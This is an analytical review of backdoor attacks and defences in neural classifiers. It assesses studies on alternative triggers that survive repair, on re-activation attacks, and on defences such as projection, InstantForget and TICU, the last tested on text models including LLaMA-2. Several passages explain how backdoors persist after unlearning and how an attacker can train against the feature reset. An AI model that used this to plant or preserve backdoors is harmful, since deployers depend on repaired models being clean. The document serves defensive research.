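Abad and colleagues describe a backdoor by what its trigger does to the hidden features, in this case the 512 numbers that enter the network's last layer. The *backdoor direction* is the normalised difference between the mean features of triggered images, $\mu_{\text{trig}}$, and the mean features of clean ones, $\mu_{\text{clean}}$:

$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\|}$$

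Dividing by the length leaves only the direction in which the trigger moves the features, without the distance.

This example uses two cat images and the toy network from the earlier sections, keeping only the features $a_1$ and $a_4$, so the cat score is $2a_1$ and the target score is $3a_4$.

| | Clean $(a_1,a_4)$ | Triggered $(a_1,a_4)$ | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cat | (4, 0.1) | (5.6, 4.7) | (1.6, 4.6) |
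| Second cat | (2, 0.3) | (3.2, 5.3) | (1.2, 5.0) |
| Mean | (3, 0.2) | (4.4, 5.0) | (1.4, 4.8) |

The mean shift has length 5, so $d=(0.28,\,0.96)$. The trigger mainly raises $a_4$, the backdoor feature, and raises $a_1$ slightly.

To test whether this direction controls the label, Abad and colleagues moved the features of 100 CIFAR-10 images along $d$ in a ResNet18 with a patch backdoor. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% when the features moved 60% as far as the trigger moves them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. The direction therefore captures most of this trigger's effect. The test is easy to pass, though, because the full shift roughly recreates the features of triggered images, which the network already assigns to the target label.

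### Why other triggers should exist

The argument that alternative triggers exist assumes that the features of clean images outside the target class vary little along $d$, and that the trigger shifts them all far enough along $d$ for the images to get the target label. It also assumes that the network is *contractive*, meaning that it maps many different images to nearby features. For example, ResNet18 reduces the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image to 512 features. Near any image, at least 2,560 independent directions of pixel change therefore leave the features unchanged to a first approximation. Many pixel changes must then produce nearly the same shift as the trigger, and Abad and colleagues conclude that backdoor training inevitably creates alternative triggers.

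This conclusion is weak, since changing a patch's colour very slightly gives another working trigger. The argument doesn't establish how different the alternatives look, whether any one of them works on many images, or whether any still work after a repair. Clean networks are also contractive, so many different images map to the features of each ordinary class too.

Whether alternative triggers survive depends on what the repair changes. In the toy network, fine-tuning could stop the planted trigger from raising $a_4$ but leave the weight of 3 on $a_4$. Any other image change that raised $a_4$ enough would then still produce the target label. If fine-tuning instead cut that weight to zero, all such changes would stop working. Abad and colleagues believe that unlearning moves the features of triggered images back towards those of clean ones, while the target class keeps a large weight along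 $d$. They infer this because alternative triggers still work on repaired networks.

The evidence is older and better for networks that nobody has repaired. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) describes a study in which people with basic knowledge of machine learning examined classifiers from the TrojAI competition and made their own trigger patches. These patches succeeded 97% of the time on backdoored networks and 6% of the time on clean ones. On a five-class ImageNet network with a patch backdoor, an alternative patch succeeded 89.20% of the time, compared with 72.60% for the attacker's own.

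Each patch worked on many images, and clean networks resisted the patches, so the patches very likely worked because of the backdoor. However, Sun and colleagues tested only patch backdoors and did not repair the networks first.

### Attacks on repaired networks

Abad and colleagues planted patch, Blend, WaNet and Input-Aware backdoors in ResNet18 and VGG-19 networks. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and poisoned 5% or 10% of the training images. Their search computes a separate perturbation for each image and favours perturbations that both produce the target label and shift the features along $d$.

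They then repaired the CIFAR-10 networks with NAD, which uses a teacher network, and BAN, which fine-tunes the network with noise added to its neurons. For ResNet18, each cell below gives the ASR of the planted trigger, followed by the ASR of the alternative triggers.

| Backdoor | Before repair | After NAD | After BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.30% / 99.78% | 8.92% / 63.38% | 11.73% / 80.88% |
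| Blend | 83.98% / 99.53% | 7.86% / 79.11% | 9.44% / 87.48% |
| WaNet | 60.29% / 100.0% | 10.37% / 68.06% | 8.58% / 81.96% |
| Input-Aware | 88.32% / 92.36% | 10.43% / 85.02% | 21.13% / 74.22% |

In these tests, a planted trigger succeeds about 10% of the time even on a clean network, so both repairs nearly eliminate its effect in most cases. The alternative triggers still succeed 63% to 87% of the time.

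Abad and colleagues also tried unlearning with the planted trigger itself, which is equivalent to a defender reconstructing the trigger perfectly. They fine-tuned each network for five epochs on a dataset in which 10% of the images carried the trigger with their true labels. The planted trigger's attack success rate (ASR) fell close to chance for every attack except Input-Aware, which kept some of its effect. Alternative triggers often still worked afterwards, whether they were found before or after the fine-tuning.

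The networks and repairs differ from those in earlier tests. The backdoored ResNet18 reaches a BA of only 78.90% on CIFAR-10, while those in the *BAN* paper exceed 93%, and the WaNet backdoor is weak even before repair. BAN ran for 10 epochs with a noise limit of 0.1, instead of 25 epochs and 0.3, so a stronger repair might have left less to exploit. It is also unclear how much the alternative triggers could change the images given to the repaired networks. The main experiments allow each colour value to change by up to 32 on the 0–255 scale, but the appendix gives a default of 8, so the fall in the triggers' success rate after repair is hard to interpret.

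### Fine-tuning on alternative triggers

In the experiment closest to reconstructing a trigger and unlearning it, Abad and colleagues computed alternative triggers for a backdoored network, fine-tuned the network on correctly labelled images containing these triggers, and then searched for new alternative triggers. On CIFAR-10, they report an attack success rate (ASR) above 95% after unlearning for the patch, Blend and WaNet on both architectures.

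The table's figures are for the alternative trigger used for fine-tuning, according to its caption. The text describes the result as a failure to remove the "original trigger", which could also mean the attacker's. The table does not include the ASR of the attacker's trigger, so the experiment does not show whether that trigger still worked.

The next table gives the ResNet18 results when each colour value can change by at most 8. For comparison, the second column shows an ordinary targeted adversarial attack on the same type of backdoored network before unlearning. That attack aims for the target label without using the backdoor direction.

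| Backdoor | Ordinary targeted attack, before unlearning | Alternative triggers used for unlearning, afterwards | New alternative triggers, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98.18% | 97.70% | 97.24% |
| Blend | 96.99% | 95.73% | 95.13% |
| WaNet | 99.07% | 99.28% | 99.04% |
| Input-Aware | 22.34% | 17.76% | 10.39% |

Fine-tuning seems to have changed almost nothing, even for the perturbations it used. One likely reason is that every image has its own perturbation, so training on some of them may teach the network little about the rest.

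Abad and colleagues treat Input-Aware as a partial exception because its attack success rate (ASR) falls to near chance. But the ordinary attack succeeded only 22.34% of the time before unlearning, so there was little to remove. When the limit rises from 8 to 32, new alternative triggers for Input-Aware succeed 73.75% of the time on the fine-tuned ResNet18. On VGG-19, the ASR after unlearning is 75.80% even at a limit of 8.

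The experiment is also a poor test of the reconstruction methods in earlier sections. Neural Cleanse finds one pattern for all images, and BTI-DBF trains one generator for all images and repeats its search during fine-tuning. A network could learn to ignore such a shared change more easily than thousands of unrelated perturbations.

Fine-tuning on image-specific perturbations has removed planted triggers in other networks. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks on adversarial examples with their true labels, then on clean images. The planted trigger's ASR fell to 0.46%–1.39% across the patch, Blend, SIG, Input-Aware and WaNet attacks, compared with 4.14%–12.80% after plain fine-tuning. They did not search for new perturbations on the repaired networks. The two results are compatible, because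 a network can stop responding to the attacker's trigger and remain vulnerable to other perturbations.

### Backdoor or ordinary adversarial weakness

Abad and colleagues define the *backdoor region* as all the features that the network assigns to the target label. Every clean classifier has such a region for each of its classes, so moving an image's features into the region doesn't show that the backdoor caused the label. A change to the image can produce the target label mainly by weakening the evidence for a cat, as in the toy example for UNICORN.

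Unlike the patches that Sun and colleagues studied, these perturbations are each computed for a single image, as in an ordinary adversarial attack. On ResNet18, with colour changes of up to 32, knowing the backdoor direction gave no advantage in reaching the target label. The ordinary targeted attack did better than the search guided by that direction in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and backdoor, by at most 5.4 points, and tied in the other.

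Abad and colleagues did not run the same search on a clean network. They did test the planted triggers on clean networks, found success rates close to chance, and concluded that these networks have no inherent backdoor region. But this shows only that the clean networks don't respond to the planted triggers, not how they respond to perturbations optimised against them. Without the same search on a clean network for comparison, the success rates of 63% to 87% after repair could be entirely due to ordinary adversarial weakness. Aiming for labels other than the attacker's would have been another useful check.

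Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, ran a clean-network control for a related attack. They added a small perturbation, the same for all images, to each planted trigger to make it work again after repair. They limited colour changes to 5% of the full range, or about 13 on the 0–255 scale. The figures below for repaired networks are averages over seven backdoor attacks and six repair methods.

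| Network and dataset | Success on clean networks | Success on repaired networks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% |
| ResNet18, Tiny-ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% |
| ResNet18, GTSRB | 53.33% | 67.14% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% |
| Average | 61.72% | 79.31% |

Repaired networks are more vulnerable than clean ones in every row, which suggests that part of the backdoor often remains. But most of the attack's success also occurs on clean networks. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the setting of Abad and colleagues' BAN and NAD tests, the difference between repaired and clean networks is about nine points. It shrinks to three points (56.98% against 59.93%) when the attacker can only query the network.

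The six repairs include Neural Cleanse, so this experiment also tests pixel-space unlearning. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse reduced the patch's ASR from 93.79% to 2.01%, and the modified trigger brought it back to 96.78%. For Input-Aware, the ASR fell from 99.30% to 0.70% and rose again to 92.04%. Both final rates are above the 85% for clean networks, but not by much. Excluding Neural Cleanse lowers the CIFAR-10 average only to 93.17%, so the four of its seven networks that it left unrepaired do not inflate the average much.

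Some repairs can leave a network harder to attack than a clean one. After I-BAU, the modified Input-Aware trigger succeeded only 21.78% of the time. I-BAU trains the network to resist changes that cause misclassification, so it may have made the network less vulnerable to ordinary adversarial attacks as well as to the backdoor.

Zhu and colleagues also looked for remnants of the backdoor inside the network. Their *backdoor existence coefficient* compares how backdoor-related neurons respond to triggered images in different networks, scaled so that the backdoored network scores 1 and a clean network scores 0. Many repaired networks had a high coefficient despite a low ASR, and for most attacks, networks with higher coefficients were easier to attack again.

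The repaired network's similarity to the backdoored network fits the claim that a backdoor can survive after its trigger is unlearned, but part of that similarity may be unrelated to the backdoor. A repaired network starts from the backdoored network's weights, so it would probably resemble that network more than a separately trained clean network would, even if the backdoor were gone.

Ordinary training also produces backdoors that no attacker planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 of these "natural backdoors" in 56 normally trained models from the internet. A trigger that works on a repaired network may therefore be one that the attacker never planted. Such a trigger still matters to the user, but it isn't evidence that the repair failed to remove the attacker's backdoor.

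### What alignment with the backdoor direction adds

Abad and colleagues acknowledge that a targeted attack can reach the target label without using the backdoor. They argue that alternative triggers shift the features along $d$, so they must exploit the same weakness as the planted trigger. They found that perturbations from the guided search align with $d$ more closely than those from ordinary targeted attacks.

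Some of that alignment arises because the search rewards it. Even an ordinary attack will tend to align with $d$, since both the planted trigger and any successful targeted attack move the features towards the target class. In the toy network, the target score rises fastest relative to the cat score along $(-2,\,3)$. This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.64 with $d$, although the calculation does not reward alignment with the trigger. The result would be the same if $a_4$ were an ordinary feature of the target class in a clean network.

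*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* found a similar link in real networks. For each class, Iwahana and colleagues computed the smallest single shift in hidden features that would make the network assign every available clean image to that class. For the attacker's target class, this shift closely resembled the one caused by the trigger, even though it was computed using only clean images. We would therefore expect an efficient search for the target label in a backdoored network to find a direction strongly aligned with the backdoor direction.

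Clean networks also have such a shift for every class, so its length is more informative than its existence. Iwahana and colleagues measured how many standard deviations each class's shift was from the average length. On CIFAR-10, the shift for the attacker's target class was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations below average in networks with six different backdoors, while the next shortest was at most 0.55 below. In a clean network, the shortest was 1.48 below. Backdoor training seems to make the shift to the target class unusually short, but these measurements come from unrepaired networks.

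Mu and colleagues also found signs that adversarial attacks use this route. They ran *untargeted* attacks, which seek any wrong label. In networks backdoored with WaNet, more than 40% of the resulting images got the attacker's label, while in clean networks the labels were spread evenly. The attacked images' features were also closer to those of triggered images in the backdoored networks. For WaNet, the average distance fell from 48.13 to 15.85. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports the same pattern in nearly the same words, so it may not be independent confirmation.

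In Abad and colleagues' untargeted attacks, by contrast, the attacker's label was among the least common outcomes, at 1.03% for WaNet on CIFAR-10. They suggest this is because most images are closer to the boundary of some other class than to the backdoor region. The backdoor's strength may also matter, since the planted WaNet trigger had an ASR of 60.29% in their network and 99.50% in Mu and colleagues'. Mu and colleagues also adjusted perturbation size for each backdoor, which could have affected how often the attacker's label appeared.

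Alignment is therefore evidence that alternative triggers use the backdoor in unrepaired networks. It is much weaker evidence about whether the backdoor survives a repair, because Abad and colleagues report only success rates for the networks repaired with NAD and BAN. A more direct test would measure the shortest shift to the attacker's class before and after repair and compare it with the same measurement in a clean network.

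Iwahana and colleagues use their shift for this kind of repair, adding it to the features of clean images and fine-tuning the network to still predict the true labels. The repair therefore doesn't depend on any particular image trigger. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the average ASR over six attacks from 99.71% to 2.43%, and BA from 93.73% to 92.24%. These figures are again for the attacker's own triggers, so they don't show whether alternative triggers would still work.

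## InstantForget and TICU: resetting features or training for invariance

A defender who works directly on hidden features may not need to reconstruct a trigger image. Two methods from 2026 take this approach. InstantForget leaves the weights unchanged and overwrites the features of suspicious images as the network runs. It requires the target label but not the trigger. TICU fine-tunes the network until inserting a trigger no longer changes its features or predictions, so it requires examples of the trigger or a way to generate them.

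### Removing the direction in which a trigger moves the features

Like FeatureRE's neuron flip, *projection* edits features without retraining. It removes the directions in which the trigger moves the features. *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) tests projection under conditions that favour the defender, who has 5,000 training images both with and without the attacker's trigger.

Subtracting each image's clean features from its triggered ones gives a table of shifts. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions that account for most of them. The first, a vector $u$ of length 1, is usually close to the backdoor direction, which is the average shift. Removing it from a feature vector $h$ gives

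$$h'=h-(h\cdot u)\,u ,$$

and the network's last layer computes the label from $h'$.

Yu trained three ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of four triggers, poisoning 10% of the images. The audit tested removing between 1 and 256 directions, either partly or completely. Removing one direction completely worked best for every trigger.

| Trigger | ASR after projection | BA lost (points) | Average gap | Triggered images that lose the target label |
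|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 13.9% | 1.9 | −0.67 | 85.8% |
| WaNet | 68.3% | 2.3 | +0.11 | 32.5% |
| Blend | 88.8% | 2.0 | +0.44 | 11.8% |
| SIG | 94.1% | 0.8 | +0.75 | 6.0% |

Projection works only on the patch trigger, even though the defender knows each trigger exactly. A poor choice of direction doesn't explain the other failures, because $u$ has a cosine similarity of 0.93 to 0.97 with the last layer's weights for the target class. This similarity also means that the classifier relies on $u$ to recognize real images of the target class, so projection lowers accuracy on them from 96.9% to 76.5% on average.

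### Why the label can stay the same

Yu explains the failures with three quantities, all computed from the scores in the last layer. The margin $m$ is the target score minus the highest other score before projection. Projection lowers the target score by $\delta_t$ and raises the highest other score by $\delta_o$. The image loses the target label if

$$m-(\delta_t+\delta_o)<0 .$$

The left-hand side is the gap in the table.

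The toy network from the earlier sections (cat $=2a_1$, dog $=2a_2$, target $=a_3+3a_4$) shows how projection can fail. A clean cat has features (4, 0, 0, 0) and a clean dog has (0, 4, 0, 0). One trigger adds 4 to $a_4$ and leaves the other features unchanged. A second trigger also erases the evidence for the true class, so both animals end up at (0, 0, 1, 4). The table shows what happens to the cat.

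| | Trigger that keeps the cat evidence | Trigger that erases it |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered features | (4, 0, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 1, 4) |
| Direction $u$ | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (−0.4, −0.4, 0.2, 0.8) |
| Cat / dog / target scores before projection | 8 / 0 / 12 | 0 / 0 / 13 |
| Features after projection | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1.36, 1.36, 0.32, 1.28) |
| Cat / dog / target scores after projection | 8 / 0 / 0 | 2.72 / 2.72 / 4.16 |
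| $m$, $\delta_t$, $\delta_o$ | 4, 12, 0 | 13, 8.84, 2.72 |
| Gap | −8 | +1.44 |

With the first trigger, projection makes the classifier label the image as a cat again. With the second, projection lowers the target score by almost nine points, but the target class still scores highest. The second trigger removed evidence specific to the cat class, and projection can restore only the average amount lost, which it splits evenly between cat and dog.

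Yu reports a correlation of −0.982 between the average gap and the share of images that lose the target label, and treats the gap as a predictor of when projection will work. That correlation is close to guaranteed, because a negative gap for any one image means that another class now has the highest score. Computing the gap also requires the scores after projection, which already determine the new label. Knowing which of the three quantities differs between triggers would be more informative, but Yu's tables give only the combined gap. Erased evidence may matter. In the one set of networks measured, the cosine distance between clean and triggered features in the last block was 0.55 for the patch, 0.63 for WaNet, 0.68 for Blend and 0.70 for SIG, and the ASR after projection follows the same order.

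More careful erasure doesn't help. Yu used LEACE, which makes the smallest linear edit needed to hide a concept from any linear classifier, to erase the difference between clean and triggered features. The average ASR was still 99.2%.

Yu removes the direction only just before the last layer, so these failures don't show that a backdoor needs more than one direction. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) removed a backdoor's direction throughout the network in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. In a vision transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*. They computed the average shift at one layer, which they chose by how strongly adding or subtracting the shift switched the backdoor on or off. Then they changed all the weights that write to the stream so that none could write in that direction.

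Across 33 networks, this lowered the average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7% and the average BA only from 82.8% to 82.0%. It worked on WaNet, BppAttack and ISSBA. The clear exception was Blend on CIFAR-100, where one network still had an ASR of 53.9%. Removing the direction early may stop later layers from acting on the trigger and from erasing the evidence for the true class, though the change of architecture could also explain the difference. Karayalçin and colleagues do not offer this as a defence, because it requires the attacker's trigger.

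### InstantForget's distance test and reset

InstantForget first decides whether an image looks unusual and edits its features only if it does. Both steps use the features that enter the last layer. From 2,000 clean images, the defender computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The squared *Mahalanobis distance* of an image's features $h$ is then

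$$s(h)=(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu).$$

This measures distance relative to normal variation. If a feature varies independently of the others and has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 3 contributes 16 to the squared distance. With a standard deviation of 2, the same value contributes only 1.

The defender sets the threshold so that 10% of a second set of clean images exceed it. With 5,000 images in that set, the true rate for clean images is at most about two percentage points higher, with 95% confidence. This guarantee doesn't cover how many triggered images the test will flag.

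When an image exceeds the threshold, InstantForget replaces its features with the average features of clean images from outside the target class. The defender therefore has to know the target label, and Yu does not say how to find it. The ASR was 7.1% with this average, but 83.1% with the average of all clean images. The average of all clean images evidently often falls on the target side of the boundary, which fits the finding by Iwahana and colleagues that backdoor training makes the shift to the target class unusually short.

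In the main experiments, the reset replaces the features completely, so every flagged image gets the same features and the same label. If the network classifies the neutral vector as a truck, it labels every flagged cat, ship and frog a truck. The ASR falls because trucks aren't the target, but if the classes were balanced, only about one in nine flagged triggered images would get its true label. Yu doesn't report this share. InstantForget is closer to a detector than to a repair, and a defender could achieve much the same by rejecting flagged images.

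### Results by attack and target label

Yu tested three target labels on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the ASR, then the BA. The last figure for labels 1 and 3 is the accuracy on clean images of the target class.

| Attack | Label 0 | Label 1 | Label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.7% / 89.4% | 0.7% / 89.2% / 94.5% | 5.9% / 88.4% / 74.4% |
| Blend | 0.0% / 89.3% | 0.1% / 89.4% / 94.1% | 0.0% / 88.9% / 72.2% |
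| WaNet | 27.7% / 89.3% | 20.1% / 88.7% / 93.5% | 26.9% / 87.9% / 71.6% |
| SIG | 0.0% / 88.7% | 0.0% / 89.2% / 92.7% | 0.0% / 88.7% / 72.1% |

For label 0, Yu reports target-class accuracy only as an average over the four attacks, and that average falls from 96.9% to 84.7%. BA falls by about six points, from 95.4%, because the test also flags roughly a tenth of clean images. Label 3 is the cat class, usually among the hardest in CIFAR-10. Yu doesn't report accuracy on that class before the reset, so some of the shortfall may have existed already.

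WaNet is the hardest attack because the test misses many of its images. For label 0, the test flags 72.2% of the warped images and misses 27.8%, which is almost the same as the ASR of 27.7%.

InstantForget has the lowest ASR for each trigger in Yu's comparison with four methods that change the weights (NAD, I-BAU, fine-pruning and NPD, a method from *BackdoorBench*), although all four keep a higher BA. The baselines perform unusually badly on WaNet, where NAD leaves an ASR of 94.7% and I-BAU 82.4%. In the BTI-DBF paper, both reduced WaNet's ASR to below 7% on the same architecture and dataset. Yu planned to include Neural Cleanse and plain fine-tuning but dropped them when the code failed to produce usable results. The comparison also omits FeatureRE, BTI-DBF and BAN, so it doesn't show whether InstantForget is better than reconstructing a trigger.

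### Choosing the settings with triggered images

At deployment, InstantForget computes its averages and threshold from clean images alone, but Yu chose its settings using triggered images. Yu tried 64 combinations of the number of clean images, the share of clean images to flag and the strength of the reset, then selected the one with the best balance of ASR, BA and target-class accuracy on held-out triggered images. A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't repeat that search, so the main results are somewhat optimistic.

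Applying the same settings to other architectures is a fairer test. Yu trained eight architectures with the same four backdoors, and six of the architectures had an average ASR below 11% after the reset. The other two, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, averaged 89.1% and 72.0%. On VGG16, the distance test flagged only 10.1% of triggered images, about the same as its false-alarm rate on clean images. The defender would have no warning of this failure, because that false-alarm rate stays at the intended 10%.

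### An attacker who trains against the reset

Yu also tested an attacker who controls training and adds a loss term that keeps triggered features close to the centre of the clean ones. InstantForget has no effect against this attack. The average ASR is 99.6% before and after the reset, with BA at 88.3% and target-class accuracy at 97.2%.

The test still flags 96.9% of the triggered images. Every flagged image gets the neutral features, so almost all the triggered images could keep the target label only if the network assigns the neutral vector to the target class. The attacker's loss term would have this effect, because it trains the network to give the target label to features near the clean centre.

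A defender could check for this without any triggered images by passing the neutral vector through the last layer and seeing which label it gets. Yu suggests a related check on the target margin after the reset. The defender could also give flagged images the highest-scoring label other than the target, but Yu didn't test that, and an attacker might find a way around it. The experiment shows that the published reset is easy to defeat, but it doesn't show the same for the distance test.

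### TICU's loss

TICU, short for "trigger-invariant contrastive unlearning", comes from Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*. They tested it only on text classifiers (BERT, DistilBERT, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2, trained on film reviews, social media posts and news), so there is no evidence yet that it works on images. For a clean input $x$ and the same input with a trigger, $x^t$, it minimizes

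$$L(M(x),y)+\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big]+0.1\,\big[1-\cos(h(x),h(x^t))\big]+0.05\,\|w-w_0\|^2 ,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the network's predicted probabilities for $x$ and $x^t$, $h$ gives the hidden features, and $w_0$ is the backdoored network's weights. The first term preserves accuracy on clean inputs. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal, to make the predictions match with and without the trigger. The third makes the two feature vectors point in the same direction, although it ignores their lengths, unlike the distance that BTI-DBF uses when it fine-tunes on generated triggers. The last term keeps the weights near their starting values. The triggers come from suspected poisoned training examples, which a clustering method called CUBE finds by looking for small, compact groups in the hidden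 features. TICU then inserts the words, phrases or sentence structures typical of those examples into clean text. The defender therefore needs the poisoned training data, which someone who has only downloaded a network doesn't have.

### Invariance to known and reconstructed triggers

A low value of TICU's second term limits how much a trigger can change the classifier's output. For example, if the divergence between $p$ and $q$ is at most 0.02, adding the trigger changes the probability of any label by at most 10 percentage points. But this limit applies only to the inputs and triggers on which the defender measured the divergence.

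A defender who knows the family of triggers can train on samples from the whole family. For an image classifier with a suspected warping backdoor, this could mean fine-tuning on many randomly warped images with their true labels. The family has to include the attacker's trigger, and even then the training may not remove the backdoor. WaNet's noise mode trains the network to ignore disturbed versions of the warp, so random warps might already leave the predictions unchanged. The invariance loss would then be low from the start and would hardly change the network.

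A defender without such knowledge has to train on a reconstructed trigger. Suppose fine-tuning succeeds completely, so that an image $x$ has the same features with the reconstructed trigger $\hat T$ as without it: $A(\hat T(x))=A(x)$. For the attacker's trigger $T$, it follows that

$$\|A(T(x))-A(x)\|=\|A(T(x))-A(\hat T(x))\| .$$

The attacker's trigger still moves the features to the extent that it differs from the reconstructed one, so the guarantee from training can be no better than the reconstruction. The network may generalise beyond the triggers it trained on, as it did when training on Neural Cleanse's fixed patterns removed ISSBA, but the loss doesn't ensure this.

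The closest counterpart for image classifiers is the repair in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, which fine-tunes the network on features moved by the shortest shift $s$ into the target class. Its loss is

$$L(B(A(x)),y)+\beta\,L(B(A(x)+s),y),$$

where $B$ is the last layer and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. Unlike TICU's loss, it doesn't require the features to stay the same. The defender still has to find the target class, which must stand out by its short shift. A possible weakness is that $s$ stays fixed during fine-tuning. The network could reduce the second term by making its clean features larger, so that the same shift matters less, while the attacker's trigger grows with them.

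The table gives the attacker's ASR by attack after this repair and after fine-pruning, each with 5% of the training data.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, fine-pruning | CIFAR-10, feature shift | GTSRB, fine-pruning | GTSRB, feature shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 10.88% | 100% | 6.78% |
| Blend | 13.96% | 1.69% | 97.84% | 7.06% |
| WaNet | 0.79% | 0.52% | 10.79% | 0.00% |
| Input-Aware | 0.32% | 0.38% | 75.58% | 0.00% |

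On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning already removes WaNet and Input-Aware, so the reconstructed shift adds almost nothing. The shift clearly helps against the patch backdoor on both datasets and against Blend and Input-Aware on GTSRB. The patch result is especially useful because FeatureRE barely weakened that backdoor in the *BAN* comparison, although the two studies used different networks and poisoning rates.
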